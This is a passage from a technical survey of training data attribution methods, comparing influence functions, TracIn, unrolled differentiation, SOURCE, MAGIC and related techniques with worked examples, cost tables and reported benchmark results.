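| LoRIF | 147,456 | 1 | 4,096 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoRIF | 147,456 | 32 | 16,384 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoRIF, full gradients | 147,456 | full | 4,096 | 0.353 | 2,298 GiB | 932 s |
| LoRIF, full gradients | 147,456 | full | 16,384 | 0.388 | 2,298 GiB | 1,548 s |
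| EK-FAC | none | full | full | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |

EK-FAC's storage is for its curvature matrices, since it recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries.

LoGRA's LDS rose by 0.08 to 0.10 each time the projection size quadrupled. Curvature matters too. With the same stored gradients, LoGRA scored 0.312 and the plain dot product, which ignores curvature, only 0.058. But a small part of the curvature gives most of the benefit. With full gradients and the largest projection, a curvature rank of 4,096, less than 3 per cent of the projection size, gave an LDS of 0.353. Quadrupling the rank raised the LDS to 0.388, nearly as high as EK-FAC.

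LoRIF's advantage over LoGRA depends on how much accuracy the user wants. To reach an LDS of about 0.21, LoRIF needed about a ninth of LoGRA's storage and less than half the time. Its best compressed version beat LoGRA's best score but was slower and took 6 hours to prepare, compared with 37 minutes for LoGRA.

### A model with 70 billion parameters

The largest test in *LoRIF* used Apertus-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and 3.8 million examples from its fine-tuning data, each cut to 512 tokens. LoGRA needed 1,815 GiB of storage and 1,088 seconds to score 1,000 queries. LoRIF needed 334 GiB and 223 seconds in one configuration, and 1,335 GiB and 844 seconds in another with a larger projection.

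Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on many subsets was infeasible, so there is no LDS for this test. The test instead used a tail-patch score, which measures how much the probability of the query's text rises when the finished model is trained for one more step on the top-ranked examples for that query. The average rise was 0.18 percentage points for LoGRA, 0.26 for the faster LoRIF configuration and 0.39 for the more accurate one. On GPT-2 small, gradient methods with a higher LDS also tended to have higher tail-patch scores. However, the score covers only the top of the ranking, and it measures the effect of adding examples at the end of training, not of leaving them out from the start.

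Preparation on two GPUs took 180 hours for LoGRA and 186 to 200 hours for LoRIF. Both methods have to compute gradients, which took almost all of that time. The faster LoRIF configuration makes up for its extra 6 hours after about 25 batches of 1,000 queries, and the more accurate one makes up for its extra time after about 295. For a single investigation, preparation takes far longer than the queries. Pretraining datasets are much larger than fine-tuning datasets, and a method that computes a gradient for every example would have to process all of the pretraining text again.

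### Costs and omissions by method

In the table, p is the number of parameters and D is the size of a projected gradient for one layer. "All training gradients" means a new pass through every example to be scored, which a batch of queries can share. All the methods except the exact inverse replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix or a close variant. The last column lists what else they leave out.

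| Method | One-time cost | Cost per query | Storage | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | About p³ operations | One matrix product, then all training gradients | p² numbers | Nothing, but it is infeasible for large networks |
| Conjugate gradient | None | Many full passes to find r, then all training gradients | A few vectors of length p | Whatever the solver has not resolved when it stops |
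| LiSSA | None | Often thousands of small-batch products, then all training gradients | A few vectors of length p | Much of the effect in flat directions if it stops early |
| K-FAC | One pass and two small inversions per layer | A few matrix products per layer, then all training gradients | Two matrices per layer | Links between layers, and between a layer's inputs and its output gradients |
| EK-FAC | Two passes and two eigendecompositions per layer | As for K-FAC | Two matrices per layer and one number per weight | Links between layers, and errors in K-FAC's directions |
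| ASTRA | As for EK-FAC | A few hundred small-batch products, then all training gradients | As for EK-FAC, plus a few vectors of length p | Little, once it has converged |
| TRAK | Training several models, with one gradient pass for each | One query gradient per model and a read of the stored vectors | One short vector per example and model | Detail lost in projection, and the leverage correction |
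| LoGRA | One pass and one D × D inversion per layer | One query gradient and a read of the stored gradients | D numbers per example and layer | Detail lost in projection, and links between layers |
| TrackStar | As for LoGRA | As for LoGRA | As for LoGRA | The same as LoGRA, plus the size of each gradient |
| LoRIF | One pass, compression of each gradient, and a partial decomposition per layer | One query gradient and a read of the compressed gradients | About 2c√D numbers per example and layer | The same as LoGRA, plus detail within each gradient and the smaller curvatures |

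## Following an example's effect through the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model, so they give an example the same score whether training used it in the first batch or the last. Large language models are often trained on each document only once, and the timing of an example can change the size of its effect. The methods below follow the training run, either through saved checkpoints (copies of the parameters from different points in training) or by repeating the run.

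### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed the simplest of these methods, TracIn. Its ideal version assumes that each training step uses one example. An example's score is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that use it, with any rise counted as negative. The scores of all the examples therefore add up to exactly the total fall in the query's loss during training.

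The ideal version requires measuring the query's loss at every step, so the query has to be known before training starts. TracIn instead estimates each change from gradients:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla L(\theta_t; \text{query}) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_t; z).$$

The sum covers the steps that used example z. Here θₜ is the parameters before step t, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which scales the step. The dot product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on the query. With batches of b examples, each term is divided by b.

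Revisiting every step of a long run is impractical, so the version that people use, TracInCP, adds up the same product over a few checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(\theta_i; \text{query}) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_i; z).$$

The checkpoint method needs k gradients per example and no Hessian. Its accuracy depends on which checkpoints are used. On a small network for handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that scores from a checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients become very small once the loss has levelled off.

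"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" judges TracIn mainly by how well it finds wrong labels. The paper changes 10 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, then ranks the training images by each image's TracIn score on itself. The top fifth of this ranking contains more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, while the top fifth ranked by influence functions contains less than half. Both methods use only the network's last layer.

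Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that most definitions of influence compare different training sets, while TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the model over time. It estimates how much the query's loss fell when training used an example, though later steps may shrink or enlarge that change.

### A training run with two steps

A model with one parameter θ shows the difference. The loss on an example a is (θ − a)²/2, so its gradient is θ − a and its curvature is 1. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and takes one step on a = 1, then one on a = 3. The first step moves θ to 0.5 and the second to 1.75. For a query with a target of 2, the loss falls from 2 to 1.125 and then to 0.031.

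| Example | TracIn | Ideal TracIn | Rise in query loss if training skips the step | Unrolled differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.094 | 0.0625 |
| a = 3 | 1.875 | 1.094 | 1.094 | 0.3125 |

TracIn's score for a = 1 is more than ten times the effect of skipping that step. If training skips it, the step on a = 3 starts from 0 instead of 0.5, and θ ends at 1.5 instead of 1.75. The later step therefore halves the gap, from 0.5 to 0.25. The remaining gap changes the query's loss only slightly, because that loss is nearly flat around its target. TracIn's score ignores the later step and uses the query's gradient from the start of training, which is −2, although the gradient is only −0.25 by the end.

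The step on a = 3 is the last one, so its ideal score equals the effect of skipping it. The gradient version gives 1.875 because it extrapolates linearly from the slope at the start of the step, while the actual loss flattens as θ approaches 2.

TracInCP can get the sign wrong. With a single checkpoint at the end of this run, it gives −0.094 for a = 1 and +0.156 for a = 3. At θ = 1.75, another step on a = 1 would move the model away from the query's target, although the original step moved it closer.

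### Unrolled differentiation

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, by Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), examines how the final model would change if an example were missing from a run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD subtracts the learning rate times the batch's gradient from the model's parameters. Unrolled differentiation estimates this change by taking the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the example's weight, through every training step.

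Let Δₜ be the estimated change in the parameters at step t from removing z. It starts at zero and follows the recursion

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_t + \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \nabla L(\theta_t; z),$$

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's loss. The last term appears only in steps that use z, and it undoes the example's direct contribution to the step. The matrix I − ηₜHₜ describes how the step changes a difference that already exists. After the last step, multiplying Δ by the query's gradient gives the estimated value.

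In the two-step run, removing a = 1 changes the parameter by 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 after the first step. The second step multiplies this change by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which leaves −0.25. Multiplying that by the query's final gradient of −0.25 gives an estimate of 0.0625. For a = 3, the final parameter change is −1.25 and the estimate is 0.3125.

Both parameter changes are exact because the training loss is quadratic and the run uses each example only once. The estimated values are still too low because the query's loss is curved. They fall short by half the square of the parameter change, which comes to 0.031 for a = 1 and 0.781 for a = 3.

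In a model with many parameters, the effect of later steps on a change depends on the curvature of the loss in the direction of that change. With a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred steps multiply the change by 0.00003 where the curvature is 1, by 0.90 where it is 0.01, and by 1.65 where it is −0.05. The change also grows where the curvature is more than 2 divided by the learning rate, because each step then overshoots.

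As with influence functions, the calculation can run in either direction. A forward pass gives one training example's value for every query. A backward pass takes one query's final gradient back through the same matrices and gives every training example's value for that query.

A backward pass needs the parameters from every step in reverse order, and storing them takes a lot of space. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly by then had 300,000 parameters. One shortcut, called Hydra, treats the Hessian as zero, so changes pass through later steps unaltered. In the two-step run, this would double the estimate for a = 1 to 0.125. Bae and colleagues found in their tests that an accurate Hessian was important for good results.

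### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Bae and colleagues avoid storing every step by dividing training into a few segments. Their method, SOURCE, assumes that the average Hessian H̄, the average gradient ḡ of the example and the learning rate η̄ stay constant within a segment, and estimates the first two from checkpoints. For a segment of K steps and a training set of n examples, it computes

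$$S = \exp(-\bar\eta K \bar H), \qquad r = \frac{1}{n}\,(I - S)\,\bar H^{-1}\bar g.$$

For each segment, the vector r is the change caused by removing the example within that segment, and S gives the part of any earlier change that remains at the end of the segment. With three segments, the total change is r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁.

Suppose a segment has 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.1. In a direction with a curvature of 1, almost nothing from earlier segments remains, and the example's gradient is multiplied by about 1, as in an influence function. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, about 90 per cent of an earlier change remains, and the gradient is multiplied by 9.5. An undamped influence function would multiply it by 100, but 100 steps are too few to move the model far in such a flat direction. With one segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with a damping of 1/(η̄K).

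Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated each Hessian with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC. A version that first averages the parameters within each segment takes three times as much.

With a single training run per method, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling with a 120-million-parameter GPT-2. When the methods averaged over ten runs, SOURCE scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10. These tests removed large random subsets of the training data. When a test removed only one example, the correlations fell sharply for every method, as expected given the noise in leave-one-out retraining.

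SOURCE's advantage was clearest where influence functions had the least justification. In one test, networks were trained for only three passes through data with corrupted labels or target values. SOURCE did best, and TracIn did better than influence functions, although it had done worse than them on fully trained models. In another test, networks were trained on one set of images and then on a second, and the task was to trace the final model's behaviour back to the first set. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages, whereas SOURCE can calculate the change from the first stage and multiply it by the S of the second.

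SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over the possible batches in a segment of training, so it doesn't require a record of which batch contained the example. Two copies of an example in the same segment therefore get the same value, even if one appeared much earlier.

### Removing one use of an example

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, keep the training batches in their exact order. They define an example's trajectory-specific leave-one-out value as the rise in the query's loss when the example is removed from one step, with the starting parameters and all other batches unchanged. An example that appears in three epochs therefore has three such values.

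The order of the training steps can change the sign of an example's effect. In the two-step run, skipping a = 1 raised the query's loss by 0.094, so the example was helpful. If training takes the step on a = 3 first, θ moves to 1.5, and the step on a = 1 then moves it back to 1.25. Skipping a = 1 now lowers the query's loss by 0.156, so the example is harmful, even though the model, data and learning rate are the same.

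To estimate these values, Wang and colleagues give each use of an example a vector, called its data value embedding, that contains the estimated effect on the final parameters. The dot product with a query's final gradient then gives the value, so new queries need no further pass through training. To avoid computing Hessians, they replace each batch's Hessian with the sum of the outer products of its examples' gradients. For an example z used in step s, with batch gradients summed rather than averaged, the embedding is

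$$e(z) = \eta_s\, g(z) - \eta_s \sum_{t > s}\; \sum_{z' \in \text{batch } t} \big(g(z') \cdot g(z)\big)\, e(z'),$$

where g is an example's gradient at the step that used it. The calculation starts at the last step, where e(z) is just ηg(z), and works backwards.

The formula also shows how later data can make an early example redundant. If many later documents have gradients similar to that of an early document about quantum computing, the sum subtracts most of the early document's effect, but the effect remains if few other documents cover the subject.

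The replacement for the Hessian suits models that predict probabilities. In the two-step run, however, it would give the first example's estimated effect the wrong sign, because the squared gradient of the second step is 6.25 but the curvature is only 1.

Wang and colleagues checked the method on a small digit classifier by removing one example at a time and retraining with the batch order unchanged. Their estimates had a high Spearman correlation with the values from retraining, whether they removed the example from every epoch or only the last. The influence function's estimates correlated very weakly with those values.

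For larger models, the method shortens the gradients by random projection. On Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, it stored 171 gigabytes, about the same as LoGRA. It processed 668 training examples a second, compared with 42 for LoGRA. Much of the difference arises because the method saves gradients while the model trains, whereas LoGRA has to compute them afterwards. An engineer who wants these values must therefore plan for them before training begins.

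In that model, examples seen during a brief period at the start of training had very high influence on the final model. Influence was much lower through the early and middle part of training, then rose gradually towards the end. Choosing batches whose gradients matched those of validation data improved the model almost as much when done only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 as when done throughout training.

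The method assumes SGD, but most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that this mismatch was the largest source of error in how trajectory methods are set up, and derived a version for AdamW. Error from the estimation itself depended mainly on the learning rate and the length of the run.

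### REPLAY: exact unrolling with little storage

With Adam, a saved state contains the parameters and two running averages for each of them. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 12 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and saving the state at each of 10,000 steps would take 120 terabytes.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, recompute most of the states instead. They call the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training a metagradient. Their algorithm, REPLAY, computes it exactly, up to rounding. For a run of 64 steps divided into four parts at a time, REPLAY works as follows:

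1. Run the training once and save the states at steps 0, 16, 32 and 48.
2. Rerun the last 16 steps from step 48 and save the states at steps 48, 52, 56 and 60.
3. Rerun the last four steps and save every state.
4. Pass the query's gradient back through those four steps, then delete their states.
5. Rerun steps 56 to 59, pass the gradient back through them, and continue in this way to the start of training.

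With T steps and k parts at a time, REPLAY stores on the order of k logₖ(T) states and takes 1 + logₖ(T) training runs, plus the work of differentiating each step. For 4,096 steps, the choice of k gives roughly these costs:

| Method | States in storage | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 4,096 | 1 |
| REPLAY, k = 64 | 128 | 3 |
| REPLAY, k = 8 | 32 | 5 |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | 24 | 13 |

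The reruns must reproduce the original states exactly, so training has to be deterministic.

An exact derivative can still be useless. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often give metagradients of plus or minus infinity, because the output changes too erratically as the example weights change. They measure the problem with three training runs. If f(w) is the output with example weights w, v is a direction in which to change the weights and h is a small number, they compute

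$$\frac{\big|\,f(w + 2hv) - 2f(w + hv) + f(w)\,\big|}{h^2}.$$

A small result means that the slope barely changes between the two intervals, so training is smooth in that direction. If training isn't smooth, the researchers modify the training routine until it is. As evidence that the resulting metagradients are informative, the researchers used them to alter training data to damage a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent, while the best earlier attack had only reduced it to 91.

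### MAGIC: predictions for one fixed run

MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, applies REPLAY to the weights of the training examples. It computes the exact slope of the query's loss with respect to each example's weight, then extrapolates linearly to predict the effect of removing examples. In the two-step run, it would return the unrolled values of 0.0625 and 0.3125. The linear prediction still has error from curvature, but MAGIC does not approximate the Hessian or assume that the model has reached a minimum.

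One test of MAGIC used ResNet-9, a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, and retrained it after removing random sets of 1 per cent of the images. The average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by at least a factor of ten. MAGIC's correlations fell when the test removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent, because its linear approximation is less accurate further from the full dataset.

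These scores are for one fixed run, with the same seed used for every retrained model. TRAK and EK-FAC are better suited to predicting the average over seeds, so their scores are low partly because the test uses a single seed, and not just because of the quality of their estimates. Each test on CIFAR-10 also removed at least 500 images, so the results do not directly show how accurate the values are for single images.

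The smoothness requirement can limit how much of training MAGIC covers. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary training steps beforehand were enough to make the run smooth, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that training is most unstable near its start. But MAGIC then treats the model after those steps as fixed, so its values leave out whatever the data contributed during them.

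In practice, one MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, a query took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their running time hardly rises with more queries, while MAGIC's rises in proportion, so a thousand queries would take MAGIC more than ten days on the same GPU.

### Sharing replays between queries

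Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by using each replay for several queries. Differentiation is linear, so passing back a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the queries' values. Suppose two training examples have values (3, 1) for one query and (6, 2) for another. One replay of the sum returns (9, 3). The first query's values are one third of that result and the second's are two thirds, so only these two multiples still have to be found. One more forward pass through training provides the information needed to find them for all queries at once.

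Real queries are not exact multiples of each other, so B replays give only approximate values when there are more than B queries. The accuracy depends on which sums the replays measure. MAGE uses the main directions of variation among the query gradients to minimise the total squared error over all values, but queries with large values dominate that total. A second method, SPELL, gives every query the same importance by rescaling each according to the estimated length of its list of values.

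The table shows the results for 500 queries when 1 per cent of the training data was removed. The test covered only the fine-tuning of a 92-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. The full MAGIC calculation takes 500 replays.

| Method | Replays | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Random sums | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
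| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Random sums | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, MAGE's overall error was 16 per cent of the size of the full set of values, compared with 78 per cent for SPELL. SPELL still had the higher LDS, because the LDS averages over queries and is unaffected by the scale of each one. The better choice depends on whether the user needs accurate totals or good predictions for individual queries.

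Using a fifth of the replays lowers accuracy, roughly halving MAGIC's LDS. Someone who needs to explain only 50 outputs would do better to run MAGIC on each of them.

### How much of a training run the derivative can cover

The Gemma and TinyStories tests both started from a pre-trained model. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on language models learning arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, instructions in words, and computer code. The models were trained on problems that multiply and then add, and tested on 200 problems that add and then multiply.

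Differentiating through the whole run failed for a model with 86 million parameters. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.5 per cent compounds to a factor of about 10⁶⁶, far more than the 3.4 × 10³⁸ that a standard 32-bit number can hold. Almost 45 per cent of the 512-token training blocks had no finite score. Limiting the size of the gradient made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither result was distinguishable from chance.

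Differentiating through short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, ranging from before it could solve any of the 200 test problems to when it solved 174, and differentiated through the next 100 steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. The lowest median came when the skill was just appearing. In the smaller model, a 400-step window had an LDS of −0.08, but its batches were also smaller, so the length may not be the only cause. A dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint scored near zero on the same tests.

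Accurate values for one run did not carry over to another. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of the same training blocks correlated at between −0.01 and 0.09. Differences between the four formats were more stable. Across runs, worked examples and single facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their usual share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 per cent of blocks.

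Worked examples had an average score near zero within a window, but deleting all of them during longer training left the model unable to solve any of the 200 test problems. After deleting the same amount of random data, it solved 148. The model may have relied on the worked examples partly for their format, since the test problems were written in the same way. The sum of the local scores would still have been a poor guide to what the model needed to learn.

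### When the model generates its own later data

All these methods assume that removing an example leaves the later data unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the rewards for its own actions, so changing the model also changes the data it trains on next.

This can reverse the sign of an example's value. Suppose the second training value in the two-step run is 4 − 2θ instead of a fixed 3. In the original run, θ is 0.5 after the first step, so the second value is still 3. If training skips the first step, θ stays at 0, the second value is 4, and the second step takes θ to the query's target of 2. Skipping the first example therefore lowers the query's loss by 0.031, whereas it raised the loss by 0.094 when the second value was fixed. Unrolling gives +0.0625 with the data held fixed and −0.0625 when it includes the change in the data.

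Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, analyses the two questions in general. He uses "replay" for rerunning the altered learner on the recorded data and "intervention" for letting it collect new data. The effect under intervention is the average effect under replay plus a correction for how the removal changes the probability of each possible future. He proves that the two effects can have opposite signs even in a two-step bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown rewards.

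Better replay methods cannot supply the correction in general. Rege constructs environments that have the same probability for every future and the same effect of the removal along each one, but differ in the effect under intervention. The effects differ because the data respond differently to a changed learner, which replaying recorded data cannot reveal.

The correction can be recovered by reweighting recorded futures according to how much more or less likely the altered learner would have been to take the same actions. This works if the learner affects its data only through its choice of actions and the probabilities of those choices are known. When the learning rate η is small and the learner never becomes nearly certain of either option, the correction is only of order η², while the effect of the example itself is generally of order η.

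In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect under intervention for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that alternates between collecting experience and updating the model. They add a term to the unrolled recursion to account for the change in later data. In a simulated moon landing, some experiences, such as actions that steadied the lander, seemed harmful when judged by the next update but improved the final model.

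They tested the estimates on two simulated walking robots by removing sets of experiences, retraining and letting the new model collect its own data. The LDS was 0.19 on one robot and 0.22 on the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Dropping the term for later data made almost no difference. That fits Rege's result for small learning rates, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds of training, which gives a changed model little chance to alter its data. Although the correlations were low, Liu and colleagues found that filtering experiences with the simpler version of their scores made training more efficient than either standard PPO or filtering by each experience's immediate effect.

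## Why gradient estimates and retraining differ in neural networks

Influence functions usually underestimate the size of an effect in regression, but in neural networks their estimates can be almost unrelated to the results of retraining. Some of this disagreement comes from errors in the estimates and noise in the retrained values, but a large part arises because the two methods measure different things.

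### The early tests

The ImageNet result of Basu and colleagues is hard to interpret because the retrained values are noisy. Their tests on smaller networks also helped give influence functions a reputation for being fragile. The smallest networks were trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and had few enough parameters to use the exact Hessian. Influence scores and retrained values had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also made the scores less accurate. Approximating the inverse Hessian made only a small difference, so that approximation was not the main problem.

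For image classifiers, they picked the 40 training images with the highest influence scores for each query and retrained without each image in turn. The table shows some of the Spearman correlations, with the networks listed roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss query | MNIST, median-loss query | MNIST, highest-loss query, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query, no weight decay |
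|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Deeper networks generally had lower correlations. Weight decay raised them on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 two of the four networks in the table had higher correlations without it. Many of the smaller differences may be noise, because the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 40 items has a standard deviation of 0.16.

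The correlations also depended on which training examples were compared. For the small convolutional network, they were high among the 100 training images with the highest scores but much lower among 100 images near the 30th percentile, whose scores were more alike. Even for the top images, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the query.

### Five gaps between retraining and an influence function

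These tests showed that the estimates often failed, but the tests could not fully separate the causes. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) went from leave-one-out retraining to an influence function in five steps and measured how much each step changed the result.

The first difference is that leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch, while an influence function describes small movements around the trained parameters. In a convex problem with a single minimum, both starting points lead to that minimum. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts.

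A linear model with two parameters shows how much the starting point can matter. The model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and both parameters start at 0. One training example has features (1, 0) and label 1, and the other has features (0, 1) and label 2, so training gives the parameters (1, 2). If we remove the second example and retrain from (0, 0), we get (1, 0). If we retrain from (1, 2) instead, the parameters stay there, because the model already fits the remaining example perfectly.

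For a query with features (0, 1) and label 2.5, the full model's squared error is 0.25. Retraining from scratch without the second example raises the error to 6.25, so that example has a leave-one-out value of +6. Continuing to train from the full model's parameters without the example gives a value of 0, as does the influence function, because a perfectly fitted example has a gradient of zero. Bae and colleagues call the difference between the two retraining results the warm-start gap.

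The delivery model from the start of the report has only one minimum, so it has no warm-start gap, but it can illustrate the other four changes. The deliveries took 8, 12, 16, 20 and 44 minutes. Suppose training stopped at θ = 18, before reaching the mean of 20, and we want to know the effect of removing the 20-minute delivery. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it and adds one more. The damping λ is 2.

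| Procedure | Change in θ from 18 | Gap from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch until training converges | +2.000 | |
| Start from the trained model | +2.000 | 0 |
| Add the pull of damping | +0.889 | 1.111 |
| Replace the labels with the trained model's predictions | −0.222 | 1.111 |
| Use a linear approximation | −0.200 | 0.022 |
| Stop the LiSSA solver after five terms | −0.184 | 0.016 |

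Removing the 20-minute delivery leaves the mean at 20, so the change of +2 comes entirely from finishing the training. Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty of (λ/2)(θ − 18)², which pulls the parameter towards its trained value of 18 and creates the proximity gap.

Replacing the labels with the model's own predictions removes the effect of the unfinished training. All five labels become 18, so the trained model is already at a minimum, and only the removal can move it. The 20-minute delivery had been pulling θ upwards, so removing it lowers θ. Bae and colleagues call the resulting difference the non-convergence gap. They argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect, because they leave out the effect of extra training, which is a nuisance to anyone studying a single example.

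The last two rows contain what they regard as actual errors, the linearisation error and the solver error.

### What influence functions approximate

The fourth row of the table is an example of what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write f(θ, x) for the model's output, θₛ for the trained parameters, and z = (x, t) for the example to remove. The PBRF is the set of parameters that minimises

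$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta_s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L\big(f(\theta, x), t\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_s\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to θₛ. The penalty D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new prediction y lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old prediction yₛ:

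$$D_i(y, y_s) = L(y, t_i) - L(y_s, t_i) - \nabla_y L(y_s, t_i)^{\top}(y - y_s).$$

For squared error, it is (y − yₛ)². The PBRF therefore describes how the trained model would differ if we made it fit z less well while changing everything else as little as possible. An influence function with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix is the linear approximation to this difference.

Bae and colleagues measured the five gaps on tasks ranging from regression and digit recognition to language modelling with a small transformer. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the networks' outputs. For logistic regression, all five gaps were small. In the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps dominated, and the linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. The non-convergence gap was the largest for the transformer, which they trained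 for only ten epochs to avoid overfitting.

They also compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with three kinds of measured change on MNIST. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
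| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates clearly track the PBRF much better than they track retraining. They may still contain some information about retraining, even though their correlations with it are near zero. With 20 removals, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.23, and noise in the individual training runs pushes the measured correlations towards zero.

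Stronger damping lowers the solver and linearisation errors but increases the proximity gap. Longer training shrinks the non-convergence gap. Wider networks have less linearisation error because they behave more linearly. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and how well gradient estimates agree with retraining. Both groups found that weight decay improved agreement in their tests on small networks.

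Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as an alternative standard for judging influence functions, since tasks such as finding wrong labels don't require exact leave-one-out values. But the difference between the PBRF and leave-one-out retraining matters for machine unlearning. In the two-parameter model, the PBRF for removing the second example is zero, so the adjusted model would still predict that example's label perfectly, while a model trained without it would predict 0.

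### How influence fades during retraining

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined the mathematics behind the estimates and identified five questionable assumptions. They concluded that four of them can be repaired:

- **The loss is convex.** Convexity guarantees that each choice of example weights leads to one set of final parameters. A weaker condition is enough for small changes. If the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and the Hessian is invertible, there is a nearby point where the gradient of the reweighted loss is also zero. Influence functions correctly estimate the direction to that point, but retraining may end somewhere else.
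- **The Hessian has a stable inverse.** In their ResNet experiments, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation was only of order 0.0001. They suggest keeping only the directions with the largest curvatures, as the Arnoldi method does, although that method gave poor estimates in the language-model test described earlier.
- **The path of training does not matter.** Following the training run, as TracIn does, addresses this problem.
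- **The effects of separate training steps add up.** TracIn makes this assumption, and the Hessian term in unrolled differentiation corrects it.
- **A small change in an example's weight causes a proportionally small change in the final parameters.** This is the assumption they could not repair.

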